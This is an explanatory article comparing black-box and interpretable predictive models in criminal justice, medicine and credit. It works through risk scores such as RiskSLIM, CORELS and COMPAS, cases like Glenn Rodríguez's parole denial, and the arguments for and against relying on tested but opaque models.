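# Black-box and interpretable models in high-stakes decisions: accuracy, hidden data errors and leakage

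## What black-box and interpretable models are

A predictive model is a rule, usually a formula or a computer program, that turns facts about a case into an estimate of something not yet known. A judge setting bail may receive an estimate of the chance that the defendant will be arrested again. Lenders use models to estimate the chance that a borrower will default, and hospitals use them to estimate a patient's risk of stroke or seizure. These are high-stakes decisions because an error can seriously harm someone's health, liberty, safety or livelihood. Many of the models used in them are black boxes, meaning that nobody outside the company that made the model, or nobody at all, can follow how it calculates its estimates.

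Researchers disagree about how much that matters. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argued that institutions should replace such models with ones people can read, and that doing so would rarely reduce accuracy. Others think it is enough to test a model thoroughly, or to explain it afterwards with a separate method.

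### Training, testing and AUROC

Model builders start with past cases and their recorded outcomes, called labels. A training algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as the model's form allows. A close match on the training cases is little evidence that the model will work on new ones, because a flexible enough model can store the labels. Builders therefore leave some cases, called the test set, out of training and count the model's errors on them.

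In *Statistical Modeling*, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) described two projects from his years as a consultant that show the procedure. The first aimed to predict ozone levels in Los Angeles 12 hours ahead from more than 450 weather variables. Breiman's team had seven years of records, trained on the first five and tested on the last two. The final model raised too many false alarms, and he considered the project a failure. The second aimed to tell from a compound's mass spectrum (a record of the weights of the fragments it breaks into) whether it contained chlorine. He randomly split 30,000 compounds into 25,000 for training and 5,000 for testing, and got 95% accuracy. The ozone split is the more demanding kind of test because the model has to forecast years outside its training data, as it would in real use, while a random split only tests it on data similar to what it was trained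 on. Where data are scarce, researchers often use cross-validation instead. They split the data into, say, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, repeat until every part has been used for testing, and average the results.

The share of correct yes-or-no answers depends on the cutoff between yes and no. Many studies avoid choosing a cutoff by reporting the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a model scores five released prisoners, and police later rearrest two of them. Those two had scores of 3 and 1; the other three had 2, 0 and −1. There are 2 × 3 = 6 ways to pair a rearrested person with one who was not rearrested. The rearrested person has the higher score in every pair except the one with scores of 1 and 2, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A random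 ranking gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling every score leaves it unchanged, even if the resulting risks are absurd. Calibration is a separate property. In a well-calibrated model, about 30 in 100 people given a 30% risk have the outcome. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) includes an example of a model that was well calibrated but could not rank people. This comparison model, for a bank's marketing calls, assigned every customer the same 11.9% chance of opening an account. In fact 11.3% did, so the calibration was almost perfect, but the AUROC was 0.5 and the model was useless for deciding whom to call.

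### Two meanings of "black box"

Rudin distinguishes two kinds of black-box model, though a model can be both. The first is too complicated for any human to comprehend, as deep neural networks usually are. The second is proprietary, and its owner keeps the formula secret.

COMPAS is the standard example of a model that is opaque because it is secret. US courts use this commercial tool in bail and parole decisions to estimate the risk of a new arrest. It draws on more than 130 factors. Experts designed it from surveys, without any standard machine-learning algorithm, and Rudin takes its documentation to suggest that it would count as interpretable if the company published it. A large neural network would remain opaque even if its developer published every weight.

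Analysts checking a complicated but open model at least know which inputs it uses, and they can take it apart or run it on any cases they like. They may have no way to run a secret model at all, even if it is simple. Secrecy also gives a vendor a reason to make a formula longer, because outsiders can easily reconstruct a very short one from its outputs.

### Interpretable models and explained black boxes

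An interpretable model is one whose form its builders constrain so that people can follow how it reaches a prediction. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, add that the constraints depend on the field of use, and write the task as an optimisation. Among all models of a given type, find the one with the smallest value of

average loss on the training cases + C × interpretability penalty,

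subject to any hard limits on its form. The loss measures how wrong the predictions are. The constant C sets how much accuracy the builder would give up for a simpler model. If the penalty counts the conditions in a model and C is 0.01, an extra condition earns its place only by removing at least one percentage point of training error.

For tabular problems, the usual constraint is sparsity, which means the model uses few inputs or few conditions. Another is monotonicity, which means the prediction can move in only one direction as an input rises. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) applies monotonicity to a prison risk score. Predicted risk must rise with adverse indicators and fall as a prisoner responds to rehabilitation, because the staff who use the score expect this.

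Constraints can reduce accuracy, some more than others. Ustun and Rudin worked with Massachusetts General Hospital on a score for seizures in intensive care. The doctors wanted the score to use at most four inputs and to follow medical rules, such as never lowering a patient's risk because of earlier seizures. The resulting score had an AUROC of 0.801. A logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs, converted into a probability) without these limits used 29 inputs and reached 0.844. When each input could only move the risk in the medically expected direction, the regression used 26 inputs and reached 0.845, so the loss came from the limit on the number of inputs and the other restrictions on form. Interpretability is a matter of degree with no agreed cutoff, and a weighted sum of 26 inputs is arguably still quite readable.

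A post hoc explanation describes a black-box model's output without changing the model. A separate method, such as LIME or SHAP, generates the explanation, typically by estimating which inputs raised or lowered the output. The explanation only summarizes the model's calculation, so people also have to check how faithful it is, whereas they can read an interpretable model's calculation directly.

### What the models look like

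A decision tree is a flow chart of questions, with a prediction at the end of each branch. A sparse tree has only a handful of questions. A rule list is simpler, because the user goes down the list and stops at the first rule that fits. Rudin prints one that an algorithm called CORELS built from data on Broward County, Florida. The whole model has three rules and a default. The first rule predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, the second for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and the third for anyone with more than three prior offences. For everyone else, the model predicts no arrest.

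A point score adds up a few small whole numbers. Doctors used such scores long before machine learning reached hospitals. A panel of experts drew up one of them, CHADS2, to assess stroke risk. A patient gets one point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. The risk rises from 1.9% for a total of 0 to 18.2% for a total of 6.

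A generalized additive model (GAM) adds up one curve per input:

score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(prior arrests) + …

Anyone can plot each curve in a GAM and see what the model does with that input. Rudin (2025) points out in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that a linear model's score has to change by the same amount for every year of age, whereas a GAM's curve can bend, letting the risk of reoffending fall through early adulthood and then level off. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a modern GAM whose curves come from boosting, which builds a model out of many small corrections. It may also include some terms for pairs of inputs, which people can view as heat maps.

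Gradient-boosted trees, such as XGBoost and CatBoost, are also black boxes. They are sums of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. A person could read any one tree, but nobody can keep hundreds in mind and add them up. A neural network passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums, with a simple nonlinear step after each, and may have millions of weights or more. A tabular foundation model, such as TabPFN, is a neural network pretrained on many tables. Given a new table with some cases labelled, it predicts the missing labels without further training, so it produces no separate formula for that table.

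A model's type does not determine whether it is interpretable or a black box. For example, a decision tree with 200 conditions is a black box for most practical purposes.

### A risk score worked by hand

The following score estimates the chance that a released prisoner is arrested within three years. Ustun and Rudin's RiskSLIM algorithm produced the score, which Rudin reprinted in her 2018 paper.

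| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | +1 |
| Five or more prior arrests | +1 |
| Prior arrest for a local ordinance | +1 |
| Age 18 to 24 at release | +1 |
| Age 40 or over at release | −1 |

| Total | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

Take a man who leaves prison at 22 with three prior arrests, one of them for breaking a local ordinance. He gets a point for having at least two arrests, none for five, one for the ordinance and one for his age. His total is 3. The risk follows from the logistic formula

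p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score − 1))).

For a total of 3, the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) = 1 / 1.135 = 0.881, which matches the 88.1% in the table. It also gives the other five printed risks. The "− 1" is a constant in the fitted model and is not one of the points. Each extra point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7.

A man who leaves prison at 39 with six prior arrests, none for an ordinance violation, has a total of 2 and a risk of 73.1%. If he had left at 40, his total would be 1 and his risk 50.0%. A 23-point drop from turning 40 looks odd, and a judge with the card can see it and discount it. The judge can also see what the card leaves out, such as how serious the latest crime was.

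An optimiser chose both the items and the points in the RiskSLIM score, though it looks like something a committee might have drafted. Ustun and Rudin had data on 22,530 released prisoners, 59% of whom were arrested again, and 48 candidate inputs. They limited the score to five inputs, with whole-number points between −5 and 5, and the algorithm minimised the logistic loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions most heavily. The usual shortcut is to fit an ordinary logistic regression and then rescale and round its weights. On these data the shortcut ranked people almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.692 against 0.699. However, its predicted risks were off by 24 percentage points on average, against 2.4 for RiskSLIM, so they would have badly misled a court that relied on them.

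An AUROC of 0.70 is modest because in about three out of ten pairs, the person who was arrested again did not have a higher score than the person who was not. A readable score is not necessarily a good one, but it can at least be stable. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) reports that on a large data set from Kentucky, five rounds of cross-validation gave five identical RiskSLIM scores for drug offences over two years, and five identical scores for violent offences.

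### Kinds of data, and two ways they mislead

Tabular data come in rows and columns, where each column holds a variable that means something by itself, such as age or number of prior arrests. All the recidivism scores above use tabular data.

Raw data are images, sound, signals or text, in which a single pixel, sample or word carries little information by itself. Neural networks have a clear advantage on such data, and sparsity is no longer a sensible goal, because an image model that used only five pixels would not help anyone understand its predictions.

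Data leakage occurs when training or test data include information that would not be available when the model is used, and it inflates measured accuracy. A model meant to detect pneumonia on admission would have this problem if its inputs included antibiotics that doctors prescribed after the diagnosis.

A confounder is a factor related to both an input and the outcome, so the input can predict the outcome without causing it. For example, carrying a lighter predicts lung cancer because smokers carry lighters, but taking the lighters away would not prevent the disease.

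### The supposed conflict between accuracy and simplicity

Much of the case for black boxes rests on the belief that they predict better. Breiman wrote in 2001 that in prediction, accuracy and simplicity "are in conflict". He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. When he showed a large tree of court delays to a group of Colorado judges, he overheard one say he had known all along that District N was dragging its feet. Random forests, which combine the votes of 50 or 100 trees, got an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability.

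Breiman's evidence was a comparison of single trees and forests on ten data sets. On letter recognition, a single tree misclassified 12.4% of the test cases and a forest 3.4%. On breast cancer the figures were 5.9% and 2.9%, and on diabetes they were close, at 25.3% and 24.2%. The single trees came from CART, a 1984 algorithm that grows a tree by rules of thumb and never searches for the best tree overall, so a weak CART tree does not show that no good small tree exists. Rudin makes this point in her 2025 reply, and adds that Breiman's "simple" seems to have covered only linear models and CART trees, which leaves out GAMs and properly optimised trees. Breiman advised going for accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards.

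Fifteen years later the belief shaped a research programme at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. The programme's announcement, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), asserts an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability, with deep learning as the accurate extreme and decision trees as the explainable one. DARPA still invited work on interpretable models, "even if their performance is less than optimal". A chart in the announcement shows accuracy falling smoothly as explainability rises. Rudin, who reprinted the chart, observed that its axes have no units and that it "was not generated by any data". She also doubted that anyone could produce such a curve fairly by comparing a tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018.

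## The case for interpretable models

Rudin argues that an institution should use a black box for a high-stakes decision only after someone has made a serious attempt at an interpretable model and found that it predicts worse. She expects such cases to be rare. She also thinks that an interpretable model often ends up more accurate than a black box because people can check and correct it, and that judges and doctors can weigh its output against facts it leaves out. Finally, she says that secrecy lets a company profit from a model without being held responsible for its errors.

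By 2018, after years of work on healthcare, criminal justice, power supply and credit, Rudin had not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. She conceded that interpretable models take more computing and more expert time to build, but thought this extra effort was small compared with the harm a flawed model can do in a court or a hospital.

### How much accuracy is at stake

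Rudin argues that the main algorithms perform about equally well on tabular data, and that changing the settings of one algorithm often matters more than switching to another. She partly blames academic publishing for the impression that the algorithms differ more. Reviewers tend to reject papers that report small gains or none, so researchers have a reason to pick favorable data sets and to put less effort into tuning the methods they compare with their own. In 2025 Rudin tied the claim to noisy problems, where people with identical inputs can have different outcomes. For example, police may rearrest only one of two men who left prison at the same age and with the same record. She thinks such data usually allow many different models with nearly the same error, some of which are likely to be simple.

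In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest that asked entrants to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. Rudin's team instead entered an additive model that people could read as a whole. She reports that interpretable models and explained black boxes performed equally well on FICO's data, and her team's entry won the FICO Recognition Prize. This evidence comes from a single data set and is described by one of the winners. However, the organisers chose the problem and the data, and they had not expected an interpretable model to compete.

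The claim does not cover interpretable models of every size. Rudin and colleagues accept that sparsity almost always reduces accuracy to some degree, especially in extremely small models, as it did in the four-input seizure score. They count a GAM as interpretable even if its curves fill a page, so a black box that beats a four-input score does not disprove the claim. This broad definition also makes the claim hard to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a better interpretable model exists but nobody has found it yet.

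### Manholes in New York

Comparing algorithms on a fixed data set leaves out the stage of a project when people find problems in the data. Rudin formed her views at that stage. From 2007, her team worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York City. Their data included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers, records of electrical cables going back to the nineteenth century, and results from a new inspection programme.

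On any fixed version of these data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Boosting and support vector machines, which can draw complicated boundaries between classes, did no better than logistic regression. However, the team could show a logistic regression to the power engineers, who pointed out faults in the data and false assumptions about how the records were produced. The team corrected the data, refitted the model and repeated the process. Its most accurate models were sparse ones built this way.

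The project is good evidence that a readable model helps while people are building a predictor. It is weaker evidence about which model to use at the end, since anyone could have trained a black box on the corrected data. Rudin accepts using black boxes as benchmarks during development. No second team tried the same job with a black box, an explanation method and the same engineers, and Rudin's 2018 paper does not quantify the gain from the corrections.

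A readable model lets people decide whether to trust it, and sometimes they should decide against it. The engineers' comments were useful because they were objections. Rudin and colleagues do not promise that being able to read a model will make people trust it.

### COMPAS and a wrong answer to question 19

COMPAS, the secret risk tool used by US courts, is Rudin's main example of a harmful black box. The US Bureau of Justice Assistance's profile *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)* describes a 60-minute assessment with 137 items and an interview. The software turns the answers into several scores from 1 to 10, including scores for general reoffending and violence. Jurisdictions pay a subscription based on their population.

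In *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017), the lawyer Rebecca Wexler described the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a New York State prisoner. At 16 he took part in an armed robbery in which a car dealership employee died. Twenty-six years later, he had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction, had trained service dogs for wounded veterans, and had a job and a home waiting. The parole board denied him parole in July 2016, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct among its concerns.

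Rodríguez found that the staff member who filled in his form had wrongly ticked yes on question 19, which asks whether the person appears to have "notable disciplinary issues". Because the weights were secret, he could not calculate how the mistake had affected his score. But he had been in prison long enough to know men with similar backgrounds who let him see their results. One man's score fell from 8 to 1 when his answer to question 19 was changed from yes to no. The staff member then agreed in writing that Rodríguez's answer should change, but nobody changed it. Rodríguez went back to the board in January 2017 with the same high score, and this time the board released him.

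Nobody can know whether the board would have released Rodríguez in 2016 if his score had been correct. His case shows that access to the inputs is not enough. He could see the wrong tick on the form, but he needed other prisoners' results to find out that it affected his score. With a published formula, he could have calculated the effect by hand.

### The arithmetic of typing errors

Rudin thinks such mistakes are common, because every extra question is another chance to make one. If each entry has a probability p of being wrong, independently of the others, a form with n entries contains at least one error with probability

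1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With an assumed error rate of 1% per entry, the results are:

| Entries | Example | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | the RiskSLIM score for released prisoners | 4.9% |
| 26 | questionnaire items behind the COMPAS violence score | 23% |
| 130 | roughly the whole COMPAS questionnaire | 73% |

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) wrote in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* that a 1% error rate could put several wrong entries on almost every form. That claim is too strong, because a form with 130 entries would have 1.3 errors on average, and about 37% of forms would have two or more.

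The last row of the table probably overstates the problem as well. The maker of COMPAS, equivant (formerly Northpointe), replied to critics in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk assessment "has six inputs only" and that most of the other items assess needs, such as treatment or training. Its own guide gives the violence score as a weighted sum of five terms (current age, age at first arrest and three subscales). Those subscales draw on 26 questionnaire items, so the company may be counting each subscale as one input. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, the critics Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) accept the figure of 26 for the violence score. They ask why anyone should collect the remaining answers, some of which are private, such as whether a defendant's mother was ever arrested. The middle row is therefore the fairest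 one for COMPAS, and its 23% is still almost five times the figure for the short score.

Data entry errors can still cause harm when a form is short, because each entry affects the score more. Rudin and colleagues describe a case in California where officials used a very simple score and someone entered a defendant's criminal history as much shorter than it was. The defendant was released before trial and murdered a bystander. Errors in a short score are easier to find, but someone still has to check the entries.

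### Three rules with similar error rates

The CORELS rule list from the previous section uses only age, sex and number of prior offences. According to Rudin, its true and false positive rates on the Broward County data are similar to those of COMPAS.

CORELS finds the rule list with the smallest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

This is the general objective from the previous section, where the penalty is the number of rules and the constant λ (lambda) sets its weight. Checking every possible list on a laptop could take far too long to be practical, even for a fairly small data set. CORELS uses theorems that rule out huge numbers of lists at once, and it solved the Broward County problem in under a minute. It also proves that no other list it could have built has a lower total, which CART cannot do for its trees.

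Keeping the model small also guards against overfitting, which is when a model fits accidents of the training data. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, give a standard bound. If an algorithm picks one of M candidate models using n training cases, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

With a million candidate rule lists, 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.029, so the error on new cases would probably be at most three percentage points above the training error. The bound only holds for new cases from the same population, so it does not cover another county or a later decade.

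Researchers outside Rudin's group reached a similar result. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (*Science Advances*, 2018) reports that COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no criminal justice expertise, and that a simple linear predictor could match it. In its reply to this article, equivant objected that the researchers had probably developed and tested their two-question scale on the same data, which would inflate its accuracy. But by the bound above, a scale with only two questions can overfit very little on a large sample. The company's request for a test on data from elsewhere was more reasonable. It also saw the result as favorable to COMPAS, since it confirmed that the tool reaches the usual standard for its kind, an AUROC of 0.70.

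Both sides therefore largely agree about the accuracy but disagree about what follows from it. For Rudin, a tie means that the secrecy and the long questionnaire bring no benefit. She and her co-authors do not recommend using the three rules in court, but value them because anyone can criticise them. One could object, for example, that the rules treat men of 18 to 20 differently from women of the same age, and that they put a man of 60 whose four offences date from his twenties in the same group as a man of 30 who committed four last year.

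### Facts the model leaves out

The COMPAS scores for general and violent reoffending do not factor in the current charge. Rudin and colleagues found a man in the Broward County data who faced a kidnapping charge, had no earlier offences and got the lowest possible score, 1. Judges are supposed to account for the charge themselves, and Rudin suspects that many do not know this.

A judge has trouble weighing other information against a COMPAS score because the score comes with no scale for comparison. The RiskSLIM card shows how each point changes the risk, so a judge can consider whether a place in a drug treatment programme should count for as much as a point.

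Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's permission. The risk-scoring tool COMPAS rated him high risk, and he was sentenced to six years. Loomis argued that the score counted his sex against him, but the company would not reveal how it weighted sex. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his challenge in 2016, stressing that the score was only advisory and that judges could discount it. The law professor Brandon Garrett pointed out that the judge understood the calculation no better than the defence did. Rudin and colleagues add that a judge in this position can either ignore the score or more or less follow it, in which case the score is no longer just advisory.

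They also oppose giving judges full discretion. They argue that judges who decide without data are black boxes too, and are more biased and inconsistent than a statistical model. One of their suggestions is to let judges lower a calculated risk but never raise it. These arguments concern what a judge could do with a readable score, and Rudin does not support them with a trial in which judges did better with one.

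### Who profits and who bears the errors

A company that charges for each prediction has little to sell if three rules on a card work as well. Rudin sees this as a major obstacle to interpretable models, and the only one she thinks needs a change of policy. The company also loses nothing if a wrong entry on its form makes a prisoner serve extra years, so it has little reason to shorten the form or make errors easy to find. Rudin compares this with the position of the credit rating agencies that misjudged mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis.

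Rudin's example from outside the courts is BreezoMeter, a company whose machine-learning model supplied Google with air quality ratings during the California wildfires of 2018. The model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities when other models showed dangerous pollution and people were finding ash on their cars. She notes that the US Environmental Protection Agency's free index would have given a reliable answer. She also says that the public will never find out what went wrong. Without knowing the cause, we cannot use the episode to show that an interpretable model would have avoided the mistake.

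The usual defence of secrecy is that companies will not invest in research if rivals can copy the result. Rudin, Wang and Coker find this reasonable for COMPAS, which took years of sociological work, but they reply that academics will build equally accurate recidivism models for free. Their reply is convincing for recidivism, where public records supply much of the data, but less so for fields where someone has to pay to collect the data.

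Wexler adds evidence from forensic software that bears on the claim that disclosure ruins companies. The developer of TrueAllele, a program that matches DNA samples, told courts that showing its source code to the defence could put him out of business. His main rival, STRmix, lets defendants examine its code under a protective order and claims 54% of the US market. Its developer said that customers pay for training and support. Secrecy can also have motives other than profit. New York City's medical examiner fought for years to withhold the code of a program it had developed with public money. When a federal judge ordered the city to give the code to one defendant, expert witnesses soon found an undisclosed function that was likely to help prosecutors.

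Another defence of black-box models is that people will game a published score. Rudin answers that a score people can game is probably measuring the wrong thing. For example, anything that improves a credit score should also make someone a better borrower. The worry is also weak for the three CORELS rules, because a defendant cannot change his age or past offences. It is stronger for a questionnaire that relies partly on what defendants say about themselves.

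### Secret rather than complicated

COMPAS is stronger evidence for publishing formulas than for simplifying them. In its reply to Rudin's group, the company described the model as a logistic regression on a small number of transformed inputs. If that is right, publishing the model would have helped Rodríguez and Loomis without any change to it. The case against models that are published but too complicated to follow needs other evidence, such as the manhole project.

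Secrecy also made it hard to settle the best-known criticism of COMPAS. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, concluded that the software was biased against Black people. Part of the evidence was a regression in which race still predicted a higher score after adjusting for age, sex and criminal history. The regression assumed that the score changes by the same amount for every year of age, as the formula in the company's guide implies.

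Rudin, Wang and Coker tested this assumption by plotting the general score against age. At each age the lowest scores should belong to people with no criminal record, and if the formula were right, those scores would form a straight line. Instead they formed a curve, falling by about 0.056 a year up to the age of 33, by 0.032 a year until 50 and by 0.021 a year after that. Black defendants in the data were younger on average, so a regression that assumes a straight-line effect of age can attribute part of the effect of youth to race. After the age curve was subtracted, adding race to a boosted-tree model of the remaining score reduced the typical error only slightly, from 0.520 to 0.506. The company later said that its guide contained only an informal description.

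ProPublica's other finding does not depend on the regression. Its *Technical Response to Northpointe* repeats that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely to have been labelled higher risk than white defendants who did not reoffend. Rudin's group does not dispute the numbers, but replies that a model using only age is just as unfair by this measure. Whether such a gap amounts to bias depends on the definition of fairness. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* says flatly that ProPublica's findings "were not validated", but it is not independent support because Rudin co-authored that paper too.

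The reconstruction has weaknesses, and the researchers behind it say that only the company could confirm it. In 2018 they found that COMPAS seemed to depend little on criminal history, and Rudin repeated this finding in her own paper. The company replied that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the researchers had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, a clearer link with criminal history began to appear. In *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, Alexandra Chouldechova of Carnegie Mellon University raised a different objection, that bias from unrepresentative data may be no easier to detect in a simple model than in a black box.

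Much of the evidence in this section comes from people already committed to interpretable models. Rudin worked on the manhole project, the winning FICO entry, CORELS and the reconstruction of COMPAS. The *Science Advances* article and Wexler's reporting are independent of her and support the claims about COMPAS's accuracy and secrecy.

### COMPAS and similar tools since

The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in 2017. By 2020 the company that makes COMPAS was seeking a patent, which would have let it publish the model while keeping its rights, and Rudin's group welcomed this as a big change. *Algorithmic Criminal Justice* (2026) still describes COMPAS as proprietary, and says courts have generally upheld trade secrecy when defendants asked to examine such tools. The company has said that every agency using its tools has full access to the variables and the scoring, but the people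 being scored do not have that access.

Louisiana's corrections department developed its own risk score, TIGER, with Louisiana State University. ProPublica and Verite News report that the project began with a federal initiative to reduce prison populations, and that one of its creators said it was meant to "treat criminal thinking" (WWNO, 2025). A moderate risk rating now makes a prisoner ineligible for parole. Past parole violations weigh heavily in the score, and one prisoner lost his chance of release partly because he had broken parole three decades earlier by drinking and staying out after curfew. No vendor's profit was involved, so public ownership does not by itself prevent this kind of harm.

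The Colorado General Assembly reports that a random audit of one parole risk tool found error rates of up to 98% in some cases, and that the corrections department is re-examining more than 1,700 assessments. Rudin's assumed error rate of 1% per entry may therefore be far too low. The General Assembly's remedy, in *Accurate Documents for Parole Determinations* (2026), is a team that reviews whether staff complete assessments accurately and consistently. Rudin would regard checking these inputs as addressing only half of the problem.

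Michigan planned to start testing a new system for classifying prisoners on 1 December 2026, with technology from the nonprofit Recidiviz. The classification affects how freely prisoners can move and which programmes they can join. Cartwright (2026) reported in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* that officials expect the system's predictions of violence to be about 30% more accurate, but their announcement did not explain how they had calculated the figure. Without that explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether a published score based on a few factors would have achieved the same gain.

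## The case for black boxes that are tested or explained

Defenders of black boxes disagree about whether careful testing is enough. Some say that nobody needs to follow a model's calculation if testing shows that its results are reliably good. Others think people need an account of how the model reached its output, but that a separate method can supply one afterwards.

### Treatments that nobody can explain

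The philosopher Alex London made the best-known argument for testing in 2019. He noted that doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that after half a century of prescribing lithium they are still unsure why it stabilises mood. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), who criticise the argument in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, add penicillin and electroconvulsive therapy as examples. Patients accept such treatments because experience and trials show that they help, and London saw no reason to hold an accurate model to a different standard.

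London contrasted medicine with structural engineering. Engineers can explain why a bridge will carry a load because they know almost all the causes that matter. Doctors know far fewer, and plausible theories have often misled them. Surgeons long treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed this was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because more people in that group than in the control group were getting cancer and dying. London concluded that test results in medicine often have a firmer basis than the theories behind the treatments.

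Doctors' judgement is opaque too. When a patient differs from the people in clinical trials, a doctor adjusts for age, other illnesses and many other factors, often without being able to explain how, and a colleague with the same facts may decide differently. A computer model has the advantage that anyone with enough cases can measure how often it is right.

On this view, choosing a less accurate model because it is readable can lead to more deaths. Suppose a screening programme covers 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom have a disease. A black box that detects 90% of them misses 100 people, and a readable model that detects 87% misses 130. London called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that the benefits to patients outweigh such losses.

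London also doubted that people can learn what they want to know by reading a model. One hospital model linked a negative cocaine test to a higher chance of readmission. Someone who sees this link still does not know what the negative result indicates, or what would keep the patient from coming back. Worse, they may mistake the link for a cause and act on it. London interpreted the asthma case, covered in a later section, as this kind of misuse of a prediction.

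### What the tests would have to measure

London thought a model needed more than a good AUROC on stored records. He wanted developers to name the exact task for which they had tested it, much as a drug's label names the conditions it treats, and to test it on several data sets that reflect the variety of real use. Before hospitals adopted the model, a trial should compare it with standard care and measure patient outcomes. Afterwards, hospitals should keep checking it as their practice changed.

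The comparison of black-box models with aspirin holds for a model that has done well in a clinical trial, as AI-supported mammography has in Sweden, but not for one that has only a good test score. A drug trial measures whether patients recover, while a test on stored records measures only whether predictions are correct.

Test scores can also mislead. Rudin and colleagues cite work by Afnan and colleagues on fertility clinics, which use black-box models to help choose which embryos to implant even though no randomised trial has tested the models. Afnan and colleagues found that one reported AUROC was too high because the test included many obvious cases. Suppose a model ranks a viable embryo above a plausible but failing one only 60% of the time. If half of the failing embryos in the test are so badly damaged that the model always ranks them last, the AUROC is 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.80,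 although the model is no better at the decisions that embryologists find hard.

London's argument also assumes that the readable model is less accurate. If Rudin is right that real accuracy gaps are rare on tabular data, London's objection seldom applies, because choosing an equally accurate simple model sacrifices nothing. Rudin accepts a black box that beats every serious attempt at an interpretable model. The remaining disagreement is partly about the burden of proof and partly about whether tests catch the mistakes that a reader would catch. Glenn Rodríguez's parole case counts against relying on tests alone, because no measure of COMPAS's average accuracy would have revealed the wrong tick on his form.

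### Reliability as a reason for belief

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma made a more general case for testing in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). They start from reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. A nurse who reads 39 °C on a good thermometer is justified in believing the patient has a fever, even if she doesn't know how the thermometer works.

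Durán and Jongsma apply the same standard to algorithms and call it computational reliabilism. Evidence of reliability can come from checks that the program does what its designers intended and matches real data, checks that small changes to the set-up do not greatly change the results, a record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. None of this requires anyone to follow the calculation. They add that transparency can lead to a regress. If doctors need a second algorithm to make the first one understandable, they have to trust the second one too, and they can ask the same questions about it. This is a good objection to explaining a black box afterwards, but a weak one to using a list of three rules, which people can read without another algorithm.

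Reliability also depends on which cases we count, which philosophers call the generality problem. Suppose a model is right half the time for a rare group that makes up 2% of patients, and 95% of the time for everyone else. The group lowers overall accuracy only to 94.1%, but a doctor with a patient from that group should not trust the output. Testers can measure accuracy in the group separately if they think of it beforehand. A readable model may help them notice a group that nobody had thought of.

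Durán and Jongsma do not claim that a model's reliability is enough to decide what to do. A doctor may be justified in believing the model's output and still have to consider whether acting on it is right for the patient.

### The robot surgeon

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a case for black boxes on Twitter in 2020. He asked readers to imagine that they had cancer and could choose between a black-box AI surgeon that cannot explain how it works but cures 90% of its patients and a human surgeon who cures 80%. He then asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal.

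Rudin and colleagues reply that this is a false choice, because it would disappear if someone built an interpretable robot surgeon. They saw no reason to expect such a robot to be worse, since by 2021 researchers had built interpretable neural networks that matched black boxes even on difficult image benchmarks. But classifying images is a much narrower task than surgery, and no interpretable robot surgeon exists for a patient who needs an operation now. The reply is more useful to people deciding what to build or fund than to Hinton's patient. Hinton asked whether the black-box surgeon should be banned, and a ban would lower that patient's chance of a cure from 90% to 80%.

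The example also assumes that the surgeon's success rate is already established, which people usually dispute about real models. A 90% cure rate is measured in patients, and this is the kind of evidence London asks for. A model's score on old records is much weaker evidence, and a patient could reasonably hesitate to accept a surgeon on that basis.

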